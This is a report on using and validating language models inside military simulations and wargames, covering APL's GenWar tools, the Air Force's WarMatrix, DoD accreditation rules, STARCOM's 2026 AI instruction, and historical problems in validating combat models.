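# Validating Language Models Inside Military Simulations and Wargames

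## What jobs do language models do inside simulations, and what does it mean to validate one?

Military simulations are computer programs that calculate how forces, weapons and terrain interact. Wargames are exercises in which people make the decisions in a conflict and face the consequences. Armed forces use both to train officers, test plans and decide which weapons to buy. In the last few years, defence organisations have started putting large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, inside them. On 29–30 September, the U.S. Naval War College (2026) hosted the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming. The methods for deciding how far to trust a simulation are much older than these models.

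In one turn of a demonstration game by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Maryland, the friendly side, Blue, has to choose five assets to support a mission. The players ask a language model for advice in ordinary English, and it replies with a range of options. After they confirm their orders, a combat simulation calculates the result, which appears in the chat window. AFCEA's early 2026 article *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* pictures a mock-up of this turn with fictional locations, but the sequence matches what APL's staff describe elsewhere.

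Players never see the step between their command and the simulation's result. Kevin Mather, who leads the work, told Army Times in November 2025 that code in the simulation engine reads the player's commands from a database layer and executes them automatically. If a planner types "send two fighters to cover the tanker until dusk", the simulation needs two specific aircraft, their base, route and altitude, and the conditions under which they may open fire. The planner specified almost none of this. Something has to supply the missing details, and the simulation will then calculate an exact result from whatever it receives.

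### AFSIM, GenWar Sim and SAGE

APL's tool is built on the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a government-owned program that the US military uses to model weapons platforms and simulate fights between them. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, from March 2025, says that an analyst usually writes down how each platform should behave, codes that into AFSIM and examines the output. Setting up a scenario often takes a team of specialists a month or more. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* quotes Kelly Diaz, who now manages APL's wargaming programme, as saying in August 2025 that after a week of AFSIM training "I still can't do anything in it".

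In GenWar Sim, a language model does work that an analyst used to do. The user describes a plan in plain English, the model turns it into AFSIM inputs, and AFSIM computes the outcome. APL tested whether a model could take over the analyst's role and reported "a resounding yes", but did not give an error rate.

SAGE, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, uses chatbots to fill roles that people would otherwise play. In its simplest form, it simulates something like a meeting of the National Security Council, the US president's forum for security policy, with chatbots as some or all of the participants. It can also simulate a human player's staff, foreign governments, enemy leaders, or the neutral umpire who compares both sides' plans and decides what happens.

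In October 2025 Johns Hopkins APL announced GenWar Lab, which brings together GenWar Sim, the tabletop exercise platform GenWar TTX, and the experimental cell GenWar X. Early in 2026 Mather told AFCEA that the lab was already delivering to users. APL expected to open a dedicated building for it during 2026, but as of early December public sources do not make clear whether it has. SAGE entered beta testing in August 2025, but its name does not appear in APL's October announcement. GenWar TTX, in which AI agents act as advisers and adversary leaders, seems very similar and may be the same project renamed.

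The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing describes another plain-language front end for AFSIM. The system accepts a commander's intent, checks whether the plan is physically feasible and takes its combat outcomes from AFSIM. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that the system was first used in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March. The Air Force plans the first software release for winter 2026.

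The figures APL and the Air Force give for these systems mostly measure speed. GenWar Sim returns a result in about a minute. APL's team had a new scenario running in under two weeks. More than 150 WarMatrix users cut the time to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. Those are large gains if they hold up, but none of these figures measures whether the simulated order matched the player's order or whether the computed outcome was likely.

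### Simulations and wargames

A deterministic simulation gives the same output every time it gets the same input. If ten missiles each have a 60% chance of hitting, a simple deterministic simulation records six hits. A stochastic simulation draws a random number for each missile. It will record exactly six hits only about a quarter of the time, and four or fewer about one time in six, so analysts run it hundreds or thousands of times and study the spread of results. One run tells them very little, and so does one real battle. To compare the simulation with a real battle, they check whether the real result would be unusual among the simulated ones.

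In a wargame, people make decisions, and rules or umpires determine what happens next, which wargamers call adjudication. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe the traditional turn at the Naval War College. Players write orders, adjudicators acting as "competent subordinate commanders" carry them out, experts determine any combat results, and the game advances. Simulations can take over part of the experts' work. In Global 21, a recent game at the college with over 700 participants, a suite of simulation tools helped adjudicate which ships the two sides found and tracked.

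A wargame of that size happens once, because the same players would remember the first attempt and finding 700 new ones is expensive. Much of SAGE's appeal is that it can play itself hundreds of times in a few days. Repeated runs with model players produce a spread of outcomes to study, much as a stochastic simulation does. But that spread reflects the language model's behaviour, and it doesn't establish whether people would produce a similar one.

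In this report, the host simulation is the established simulation or wargame. A generative module is a language model, together with its prompts and surrounding software, that does one job inside the host.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Defence modellers divide the assessment of a simulation into verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). Verification means checking that the simulation matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

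For the tanker order, verification would include checking that the software writes the departure time in the correct field and time zone. Validation would mean checking whether two real fighters under that order would fly and fight roughly as the simulated pair does. Accreditation would be an official's decision that the whole system is good enough for a particular use, such as a staff-college exercise, and it would not carry over to a study of how many tankers to buy.

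Validation therefore puts great weight on intended use, which is the stated purpose of the simulation, including the problem, the method and the outputs that people will rely on. APL's staff describe a fairly modest use for their system. Mather speaks of "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up human learning, and Diaz told AFCEA that modelling studies lasting three to twelve months work at a much different level of detail. In its briefing on WarMatrix, the Air Force aims higher, at "confident investment and operational decisions". Both systems get their combat results from AFSIM, but a decision to spend a few billion dollars requires much stronger evidence than a seminar meant to produce a better-informed argument.

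Validation also needs a referent, the modellers' term for the knowledge or data about the real thing that a simulation is compared with. For a missile, the referent might be the records of test firings. It is much less obvious what the referent should be for an enemy commander's decision in a war that has not happened, and much of the difficulty of validating language models comes from that.

Two kinds of validity come up often. A simulation has face validity if knowledgeable people judge that its structure or output looks right. It has predictive validity if its output agrees with real outcomes that nobody used to build it.

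### What matters about a language model

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text one fragment at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software draws one. In a wargame, the prompt usually contains far more than the sentence the player typed, such as standing instructions, a description of the scenario and a role to play.

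Temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the next word is "north" with probability 0.8 and "south" with probability 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the split becomes about 94 to 6 at 0.5 and about 67 to 33 at 2. At zero, the software takes the most likely fragment. At any temperature above zero, a planner who types the same order twice may send the host simulation different inputs, so even a deterministic host can give different answers.

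A version is one particular trained model. Developers replace versions often, and the same prompt can produce a different answer from the next one.

### Four jobs, and what being right means in each

A module's job determines what validating it would involve, and one product can do several jobs. GenWar Sim is mainly a translator, but APL also intends AI players inside it to propose and test their own moves. SAGE can play nearly every role in a wargame.

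Language models also analyze the records of games. At Global 21, the analysts fed game data to an AI system called MAGE, kept its findings separate from their own, and then compared the two. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, describes a planned contest between US service members and an AI-controlled adversary in which the service members get a review tool that includes a language model. Such analysis can mislead its readers, but it does not determine what happens in the game, so it is separate from the four jobs below.

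#### Translator into simulation inputs

A translator is right when the inputs it writes carry out what the player meant. In a traditional wargame, a competent subordinate commander does this job, taking a short written order and filling in the rest sensibly. One test is to give the same hundred orders to the translator and to several experienced AFSIM analysts, then compare what they code. The translator should match whatever an order states explicitly. The analysts will differ among themselves on how to fill any gaps, and there the translator has to fall within their range or return a question to the player.

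This job has the clearest referent, yet it is still easy to get wrong. APL's staff say that AFSIM will reject nonsensical inputs, but it could still accept a physically possible mistake, such as two fighters taking off an hour late.

#### Player or adversary

For a player, "right" could mean skilled. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that in a German project simulating fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. That result is useful to anyone who wants good tactics, but not much use for judging a model that stands in for an enemy admiral, because the admiral may be mediocre. Mather told Army Times that "we won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions", which seems the right position. The hope is that the decisions are realistic enough to make the game worth playing.

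A model's realism depends on whom it is compared with. Mather told AFCEA that how well a model can replicate an adversary is "the much harder question", and that replicating American players who are themselves imitating an adversary is "still hard, but slightly easier". The second task is easier because researchers can record a red cell, the team that plays the enemy, and compare its moves with the model's. They can't have the opposing general staff play the same game repeatedly. But a model that matches the red cell perfectly will also copy its mistakes about the enemy. *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) goes further and argues that even a model that could mirror human actions and decision-making in a wargame would not capture how weird people are.

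The standard can be much looser for brainstorming. James Miller, an assistant director at APL, admitted that SAGE with no humans in it "loves to go off the rails", but argued that the crazier games still give people something to think about. I agree that a strange game is useful if it prompts one good question. His colleague Andrew Mara also wants to look for patterns that recur across hundreds of runs, and I think that requires a higher standard, because a recurring pattern may be a tendency of the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and they concede in the subtitle that "we don't know" the answer. An analyst who sees model players escalate needs to know whether the scenario, the prompt or the training caused the escalation before treating it as a finding about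 crises.

#### Adviser or scenario writer

A language model used as an adviser makes proposals and a human decides, which makes this job look safer than it is. The model in APL's demonstration advises Blue by offering it a range of options. COA-GPT, a system by Goecks and colleagues, also acts as an adviser, generating and refining courses of action. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT alongside a method for writing structured simulation scenarios with a language model and an organised store of facts. The US Army has sponsored similar work for training, in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025). Small Wars Journal reports that the Army's Command and General Staff College held an AI-supported wargame in November 2025.

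A scenario is right if the forces and geography are accurate, the events are consistent with each other, and the players have to face the problem the exercise is meant to teach. Advice is right if it is feasible and covers the options a competent staff would have raised. Players can reject a bad option when they see one, but that doesn't help them when the model leaves out a good one. If every team in a study gets advice from the same model, the teams may also make similar choices for that reason alone. A validator therefore has to examine both the advice and what the players did with it. Benjamin Jensen, a wargaming researcher, told Army Times that most commonly used models "haven't been sufficiently benchmarked against strategy and statecraft", so exercise designers have little way to judge them except by trying them.

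#### Adjudicator

In GenWar Sim, AFSIM computes the results, so the language model does not adjudicate. A language model at the US Army War College has come closer to adjudicating. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025), writing in the college's journal *War Room*, describe a three-day student game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Faculty uploaded both sides' plans, and the model looked for the points where the plans clashed and recommended an outcome. The faculty deliberately gave it no criteria for this first trial. The model compared the plans on risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and their use of allies. These criteria happened to resemble the curriculum.

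When the plans led to large-scale combat, the faculty decided who won and the model wrote the loss reports. In one report, a southern landing was repelled and about 70% of two amphibious brigades were lost. The model produced such figures by cross-referencing the list of units in the game's handbook, but a reader who saw them outside the classroom could easily mistake them for the output of a combat simulation. There was also no single adjudicator to validate. After a government-provided tool kept freezing, the groups moved to commercial systems including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, often on instructors' own subscriptions.

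The paper compares its method to a nineteenth-century change in Prussian wargaming. The early game, Kriegsspiel, bound its umpires to charts and tables. "Free" Kriegsspiel let them rule from experience, so an inspector could no longer check their rulings against a table. A language model that adjudicates without a combat simulation behind it is a free umpire. For an analytical study, its rulings are right if, over many similar engagements, they go against each side about as often and as heavily as the best available evidence suggests they should. The War College used the model for teaching. Its instructors corrected the model's inventions, and they also changed outcomes on purpose so that students would have to divert resources to rescue a disabled ship. That ruling was good for teaching regardless of how likely the ship was to be hit.

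## What must a simulation show before it is accredited?

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), usually called DoD Instruction 5000.61, sets out the basic US rules for accrediting a simulation. The twelve-page instruction took effect on 17 September 2024 and applies to the models and simulations that support the department's processes, products and decisions. The department has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, but most of its earlier rules keep their old names.

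A simulation qualifies by meeting criteria written for one particular use. The instruction contains no pass mark, so accreditation depends heavily on who writes those criteria and how demanding they are.

### Accreditation under DoD Instruction 5000.61

The first step is to write a detailed statement of the intended use. Suppose a staff college wants a language model to play the enemy. The college might state that the model will be used in a two-day game for majors, that a human umpire can overrule it, and that the college will rely on the enemy's orders but not on the casualty figures. Accreditation would then cover only that game.

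The users then turn the statement into requirements and acceptance criteria. Verification and validation produce the evidence, and an accreditation authority, the person or organisation responsible for approving the simulation's use, makes the decision. The department wants the effort to match "the importance, risk, and impacts" of relying on the results. Each military service writes its own detailed guidance. The U.S. Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation*, a major revision dated 16 May 2025, includes an updated policy on VV&A.

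However lightly the users tailor the process, they have to record at least:

- who did the work, and when
- the version of the simulation and its data
- the intended use
- the requirements and acceptance criteria
- the verification, validation and accreditation activities, with their results
- the sources of the data, with dates
- the assumptions, limitations and risks, and how they could affect the intended use
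- who made the accreditation decision, and what it was

A generative module makes some of these entries harder to fill in. The version entry has to cover the trained model, the prompt, the temperature and the surrounding software. Listing data sources with their dates is harder still, because developers of commercial language models rarely publish a list of the text they trained on. The user may be able to date little more than the documents in the prompt.

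The department recommends documenting the process with the templates in MIL-STD-3022, a military standard from 2008. *Model Management* (2026), from STARCOM, the US Space Force's training command, describes the four templates: an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, and a report to match each plan. Different groups usually write these documents at different times, and the common format lets them share information. The templates organise the evidence but don't set how much is enough. Uncertainty quantification, the numerical estimate of how far the results may be from the truth, is only a supplementary method in Instruction 5000.61.

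### Who validates an enemy commander?

Different organisations can be responsible for accrediting and validating a simulation. In widely shared simulations, each military service has final authority over how its own forces are represented. The Department of Defense makes the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), its main military intelligence agency, the final validation authority for "non-U.S. forces and capabilities".

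On a plain reading, this rule lets a wargaming office test its own model of an enemy admiral and collect expert opinions, but DIA makes the final decision on whether the model is accurate. The rule covers allies too, since a British or Japanese commander is also foreign.

The instruction's phrase "forces and capabilities" certainly includes the number of enemy ships and the range of their missiles. It also seems to include how commanders make decisions, because a commander belongs to a force and those decisions affect what the force can do. A foreign president in a crisis game is a harder case, because the instruction doesn't settle whether a head of government counts as a force or a capability.

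It is also unclear what DIA would validate. In an older simulation, its analysts could inspect a table of missile ranges or a written rule such as "withdraw after losing 30% of the ships". An enemy commander made from a language model consists of a role description plus whatever the model learned in training. DIA can read the role description, but it can only judge the rest by watching the model play. If an exercise designer later rewrites the description, the commander is no longer quite the one DIA examined. A workable approval would probably have to freeze the description or specify how much designers may change it.

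### The stricter rules for weapons testing

The Department of Defense sets more demanding rules for simulations that replace live tests of a weapon. These rules are in *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.102, December 2024). The manual covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how much damage it does. It applies when a simulation supplies official test results that would otherwise have to come from live data. Verification and validation plans for these tests must follow the MIL-STD-3022 outline. The manual normally does not cover a wargame about a future war, but it is the department's most detailed public account of what counts as good evidence.

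The plan has to name the response variables, which are the quantities that testers will compare between the simulation and live firings. For a missile simulation that predicts a 60% hit rate, hits are an obvious choice. Miss distance and time of flight are worth adding, because a simulation can get the number of hits right for the wrong reasons.

The plan also has to give the range of conditions, such as target speed, altitude and jamming. Testers must describe any fixed condition or missing parameter that might significantly affect the results. A simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others, so readers need to know which ones the testers didn't try.

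Testers decide how many live firings they need with a power analysis, which estimates the smallest sample that would reveal an error of a given size with a chosen probability. Suppose a simulation predicts a 60% hit rate, but the true rate is 40%. If the testers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a correct simulation and want an 80% chance of catching this error, they need about 50 firings. With ten firings, they would catch it only about one time in six. If the true rate is 50%, the error is smaller and they need about 190 firings.

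The Department of Defense requires reports to quantify both statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate, and systematic uncertainty, which does not. If the missile simulation leaves out jamming, a million runs will give a very precise but wrong estimate of the hit rate. Running a language-model player a thousand times likewise reduces only the statistical uncertainty. Reports must quantify both kinds even where comparison with live data is impossible, and the department accepts rough educated guesses, known as Fermi estimates, as one aid.

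The manual also restricts extrapolation, the use of a simulation in conditions where no live data exist. Testers should plan their data collection to minimize it. Where they have no live data, they can use sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed simulation, or expert review, but the gap may still rule out accreditation. Physical laws can sometimes justify extrapolating from tested conditions to untested ones. For example, an engineer who knows how drag changes with speed can partly predict how a faster missile will fly. Nobody has a comparable law for predicting how an admiral would handle a major war from how the same admiral handled a border incident.

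Testers also may not validate a simulation with "data which was used to create, fit, or train it", which is hard to apply to a language model trained on much of the public record of military history. The department warns that combining several accredited models can produce inconsistent or wrong results because their assumptions about inputs and outputs differ. Program staff must therefore verify and validate the connections between models as well, including a language model placed between a player and AFSIM.

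### Risk-based accreditation in practice

Few training simulations get nearly this much live testing. *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes how the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division decides how much evidence to ask for. The division starts with the harm a wrong answer would do. A simulation needs a lot of evidence if somebody might die, but it may need much less if trainees are likely to discover the error as they go on.

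The assessors write the intended use, derive criteria from it, and rate the risk using the evidence they already have. They then list the gaps, drop any that have a low-risk workaround, and plan new verification and validation work for the rest. After that work, they rate the risk again. If it is low, they recommend full accreditation. If it is moderate or high, they may recommend limitations, modifications or refusal, and the accreditation authority can accept the risk or pay for more work.

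Hall and Turner illustrate this with a trainer for operators of a surface-to-air missile. The trainer is hypothetical, but the figures come from real tests. They worry most about negative training, in which trainees learn something false from the simulator. An operator who overestimates the missile's range will fire at targets it can't hit, and one who underestimates its range will let dangerous targets through.

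When the engineers compared the missile simulation with a test flight, the two missiles took very different paths. Both missed, the simulated missile by half as much as the real one. The engineers then fed the guidance commands recorded in the real flight into the simulation. The simulated missile still flew too low, which suggested an error in thrust or drag. Some of the test data were also wrong, because the real missile's accelerometers gave implausible readings early in the flight. For training, though, it may be enough for the simulation to show correctly whether a target is within reach and roughly how long the missile takes to get there, even if the path isn't perfect. The reviewers recommended using the simulation, with several limits on what it could teach.

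This kind of diagnosis depends on testers being able to separate the simulation into parts. They can check a generative module's prompt, stored documents and output filters separately, but the decision comes from one large network. They can't replace the part of that network that weighs casualties with a measured version and see whether the rest improves.

When test data are scarce, the Navy's assessors compare the simulation with a more trusted one, or ask experts whether it behaves as they would expect. Hall and Turner think experts should have the final say in almost every case, even when test data are plentiful. They say the process works "regardless of the availability and quality of validation data". That helps managers meet deadlines, but it also means the process will produce a decision even when there is almost nothing to compare the simulation with. Hall and Turner both work for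 a contractor that supports the Navy's accreditation work, and their paper doesn't report whether the accredited simulations turned out to be right.

NATO's Generic Methodology for Verification and Validation, published through the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, also starts from the user's purpose. Its distinctive feature is an explicit written argument. Assessors break acceptability into smaller criteria, gather evidence for each, and use that evidence to support claims that lead to a recommendation. The Navy's process is better for helping a manager decide when to stop spending money, while NATO's makes it easier for an outsider to find an unsupported claim, such as an assertion that a language model "understands" an enemy's doctrine. The methodology has no equivalent of DIA's final authority over how foreign forces are represented.

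### Does a discussion-based wargame count?

Instruction 5000.61 never mentions wargames, so whether it covers them depends on its definitions. The Department of Defense defines a model as a "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of something, and a simulation as a method for implementing a model over time. A wargame with combat tables and turns easily fits these definitions, because the tables represent combat and the turns move it forward. The department also lists "human in the loop events" as one way of applying a simulation.

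Verification is much harder in a seminar game, in which officers talk through a scenario and an umpire rules from experience, because it needs a specification to check against and nobody has written one for the umpire's judgement. No public ruling appears to settle whether the instruction applies to such a game, and wargamers can reasonably argue that it doesn't because the game is a structured conversation.

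That argument gets weaker once a game includes a language model. If the model replaces the red cell, its purpose is to represent an enemy, so it meets the definition of a model about as well as the missile code does. An AI adjudicator like the one at the Army War College represents combat, so it should count too. A translator supplies input to a simulation that the rules already cover, and the instruction extends to "associated data". The adviser is the most doubtful case, because a chatbot that suggests options to a player doesn't represent anything unless the designers present it as the player's staff.

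A college could therefore run the same seminar for years outside the rules, then bring it under them by replacing one participant with a language model. The instruction allows less effort when the risk is lower, so the record for a classroom game could be a few pages long. But somebody would still have to write down what the model is for and what it is bad at, and sign the decision to use it.

### Official rules for generative AI

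The Department of Defense has a manual for testing AI, but it excludes generative AI, including language models. DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), came out on the same day as the simulation manual. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a system on examples with known correct answers. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for generative AI mature. For simulations that support these AI tests, the manual refers testers back to Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102, neither of which has specific rules for generative AI.

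A generative module that counts as a model must therefore satisfy the general rules, but no department-wide instructions explain how. Under the AI manual, testers keep a set of test cases that shares nothing with the training data, and they never show it to the developers. This practice would also work well for generative modules.

Official guidance on testing during development also has little detail on generative AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions, along with more on the verification, validation and accreditation of data and models. It notes that these systems are often used for tasks they were not trained to do, so a tester has to find out which tasks a model is reliable for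 as well as how well it performs the current one.

The most useful warning in the Department of Defense guidebook is that designed experiments tend to make most machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are. In these experiments, testers try a limited number of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly in between. This works for most physical systems, and engineers know the exceptions, such as the abrupt change in an aircraft's behaviour near the speed of sound. For most machine-learning systems, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur, and a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output. Manual 5000.102 still tells testers to choose their data with these techniques, which were sensible for missiles but are less suited to machine-learning systems.

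The guidebook's remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers search deliberately for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next. The available tools for this are designed for testers who already have an accredited simulation in which to run the AI. Testers can reasonably expect to have one for an AI pilot, but they may not when the AI is itself part of the simulation.

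### What changed in 2026

The Department of War does not appear to have reissued the main rules this year. Its official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, has entries as late as 28 August 2026 and still shows Instruction 5000.61 with its 2024 date and no amendments. Its *DoW Manuals & Publications*, with entries up to 10 July, shows the same for the two testing manuals. The one new manual in that series covers cyber testing.

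The Space Training and Readiness Command (STARCOM) has gone further on its own. On 28 May it issued an instruction that covers AI models, including those that "generate content autonomously". The instruction binds only STARCOM's own people and those under contract or agreement with it, but it offers an example of an official rule for a generative module.

STARCOM requires formal accreditation before anyone uses a digital model in an official training or test event, and the approval covers a defined use. Each AI model needs a model card, a short document describing its purpose, training data, limitations and measured performance. Validators set an uncertainty budget, the amount of error they will tolerate in the outputs. The model must also succeed in at least one "golden scenario", a benchmark case with a known or expected outcome. STARCOM's example is a past near-collision between spacecraft.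 This works well for orbits, but a famous battle would be a poor golden scenario for a language model because its training data probably includes the outcome.

A major version change cancels the accreditation. The model is then partially re-validated, and the responsible authority decides whether it needs to be accredited again. Even if the model stays the same, someone who did not develop it must periodically check whether its accuracy has declined. STARCOM suggests two years as a possible interval. Operators must have a plan for switching back to an earlier version or to manual control. The instruction's example is an AI agent that starts proposing "implausible or dangerous tactics" in a simulation.

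The department's leadership is meanwhile pushing for speed. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) made AI-enabled simulation one of seven priority projects, under the name Ender's Foundry. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that the strategy also calls for a funding review of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, and lets a monthly Barrier Removal Board waive requirements that don't come from statute. The funding review gives organisers a reason to add a language model even if they have no good use for one. Instruction 5000.61 is department policy rather than statute, so the board could perhaps waive parts of it.

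Courtney reports that Congress, in the defence authorisation act for 2026, called for a team by June to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. If the framework covers models inside simulations, it could supply the rules that the testing manuals lack.

The January memo also sets a target of having the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Courtney notes that security approval alone routinely takes the services three to six months for new software. Under a rule like STARCOM's, a module would also lose its accreditation whenever it switched to a new major version of its model. To meet the target, validators would have to finish retesting the module within the same 30 days.

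## How well could combat simulations be validated before language models?

The accreditation rules specify what officials must record, but they don't supply the evidence. Evidence for validating models of whole battles and campaigns was scarce long before anyone added a language model.

Analysts had more success validating models of small pieces of combat. *A Two-Phased Approach to Model Validation* (Born, 1994) describes a project that first checked a model's components against technical intelligence data, then checked the assembled model against data from operational flights. The testers picked the questions that mattered, such as how well a defence detects and tracks its target, and designed tests to answer them.

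In principle, modellers could validate detailed simulations and use them to set the numbers in a campaign model, but the National Academies reported that very few military researchers had even tried to link the two kinds of model rigorously. The detailed models covered too little of a campaign, and they covered that part incompletely.

### Four conditions for validation by prediction

In 1992 James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, published *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* They argued that analysts can validate a model by prediction only if the situation it represents meets four conditions:

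- People can observe and measure it.
- Its structure stays the same over time.
- It behaves the same way when conditions that the model leaves out change.
- Analysts can collect plenty of data to test predictions against.

The four conditions apply to the situation being simulated, so better programming doesn't help if the situation doesn't meet them. A missile on a test range meets all four fairly well. Instruments record its path, drag will work the same way next year, engineers know most of the outside conditions that matter, and testers can fire more missiles if they have the money.

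Even establishing what happened in a battle is hard. After the Battle of 73 Easting, a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA collected unusually detailed records to compare with simulations. But nobody knows whether some Iraqi crews were sheltering in bunkers when the Americans opened fire, or whether bombing had already destroyed some of the Iraqi tanks. A simulation that gives every tank an alert crew could get the American losses badly wrong even if it models the gunnery perfectly.

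The structure of war also changes, because armies learn and buy new weapons. A model that reproduced the tank fighting of 1991 would not include small attack drones. Most combat models leave out sleep, fear and rumour, which vary a lot between armies. Each battle happens only once, so validation data are always scarce.

Some modellers use every suitable battle to build the model, which leaves none to test it on. A model tuned to the 1973 Arab–Israeli war may reproduce that war perfectly, but so may several other models that give different predictions for the next war.

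### Testing a simulation against exercises

Exercises partly solve the data problem, because soldiers can fight the same mock battle many times. In October 1992 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested SEES, a simulation of small-unit fights in which people give the orders, against live mock attacks on a weapon storage area at Wurtsmith Air Force Base. For one scenario, the analysts compared the ratio of surviving attackers to surviving defenders at 30-second intervals in 40 simulated fights and 20 live ones.

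The two sets of ratios looked similar at most times, but two minutes into the fight they differed by an amount that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The analysts traced the difference to an ambush in which the simulated soldiers behaved implausibly, and they adjusted the program.

The agreement at other times is weaker evidence than it sounds. With samples of 40 and 20, the statistical test finds a significant difference at the 10% level only when the two sets differ by at least about 33 percentage points somewhere. The simulation could still pass if the defenders were ahead in 60% of the live fights and only 30% of the simulated ones.

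The live fights also differed from real combat. The soldiers used lasers instead of bullets, followed workplace safety rules and fought mostly in daylight. They practised the attack 38 times before the recorded runs, whereas a real guard force would probably face its attackers once. The test is good evidence that SEES could predict exercises of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it could predict a real raid.

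The people in a simulation were usually the hardest part to validate. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) warns that adequately demonstrating validity may be impossible for some models. It says developers should use expert judgement to choose a model's numbers only as a last resort, but that many treated it as their main source.

### What the official reviewers found

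Reviewers had been complaining for decades about the evidence behind combat simulations. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) recounts that a 1975 RAND study by John Stockfisch called for "a major reallocating of talent from model building to fundamental empirical work".

Five years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in *Models, Data, And War* (1980), which draws on more than 900 technical reports and articles. GAO judged that the scientific understanding of conventional war was in "a relatively primitive state". The Department of Defense was then spending about $250 million a year on quantitative studies.

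GAO borrowed the word "squishy" for problems that have no well-defined mathematical form, such as how many forces NATO needed to defend itself. Two analysts who know the same facts can build plausible models of the NATO problem and reach very different conclusions, with no way to prove either wrong. GAO thought problems tend to get squishier as they depend more on behaviour, such as how stubbornly troops fight.

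GAO still thought models were useful. It wanted the department to review how it managed them and to strengthen the evidence behind its representations of combat. It also wanted Congress to ask how far the models used in a study had been appraised. The department replied that its existing structure and directives were satisfactory.

In 1991 Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Livermore laboratory, published *The Base of Sand Problem*, which grew out of a December 1989 workshop. They thought the Defense Department's approach to combat models was so flawed that only structural changes in management and concepts could fix it.

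*Issues and Challenges in Validating Military Simulation Models* (Elmer, 1995) cites an audit by the department's Inspector General in which 95% of the inspected models and simulations had had no structured validation. The figure is second-hand. Those models weren't necessarily wrong, but their users had little basis for knowing which ones were. In June 1995 the Air Force's four-star generals met and listed the lack of a working verification, validation and accreditation process as a service-wide deficiency.

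In December 2018, Alt, Morey and Larimer published an article in *Phalanx*, a military operations research periodical, partly to rebut the Dupuy Institute's account of the base-of-sand problem. The institute sells a combat model, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. But GAO's auditors and the Inspector General had no such interest, and I think their findings are hard to dismiss.

### When more troops lose the battle

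*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) showed that combat models can fail even when they are used only to find the better of two options. Many modellers claim that their models can be used this way, though few claim that they predict exactly what will happen.

To rank options reliably, a model has to be monotonic, meaning that extra combat power for one side never gives that side a worse result. Dewar and his colleagues studied a simple combat model in which commanders call for reinforcements depending on the state of the battle. They found that violations of monotonicity can be widespread and linked them to mathematical chaos, in which tiny changes in the starting conditions lead to very different outcomes.

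A much smaller model shows how extra troops can hurt. Its numbers are invented for this example and are not RAND's. Red attacks with 1,000 troops. Each day, Blue loses a tenth of Red's morning strength and Red loses a tenth of Blue's. Every evening, Blue applies two rules in this order:

1. If Blue has fewer than 200 troops left, it retreats and loses.
2. If Red outnumbers Blue by at least two to one, Blue calls up its only reserve, 700 troops who arrive two evenings later.

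Suppose Blue starts with 620 troops. On the second evening it has 426 against Red's 886, so it calls the reserve. By the fourth evening Blue is down to 253, but the reserve arrives, and from then on Blue outnumbers Red by a growing margin.

If Blue starts with 20 more troops, it has 446 against 882 on the second evening. It is outnumbered by just under two to one, so it waits and calls the reserve a day later. On the fifth evening, with the reserve about to arrive, Blue has 194 troops left and retreats.

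| Blue's starting strength | Evening Blue calls the reserve | Blue's strength when the reserve is due | Result for Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 2nd | 253 | Win |
| 640 | 3rd | 194 | Loss |
| 660 | 3rd | 216 | Win |
| 680 | 3rd | 238 | Win |
| 700 | 4th | 186 | Loss |
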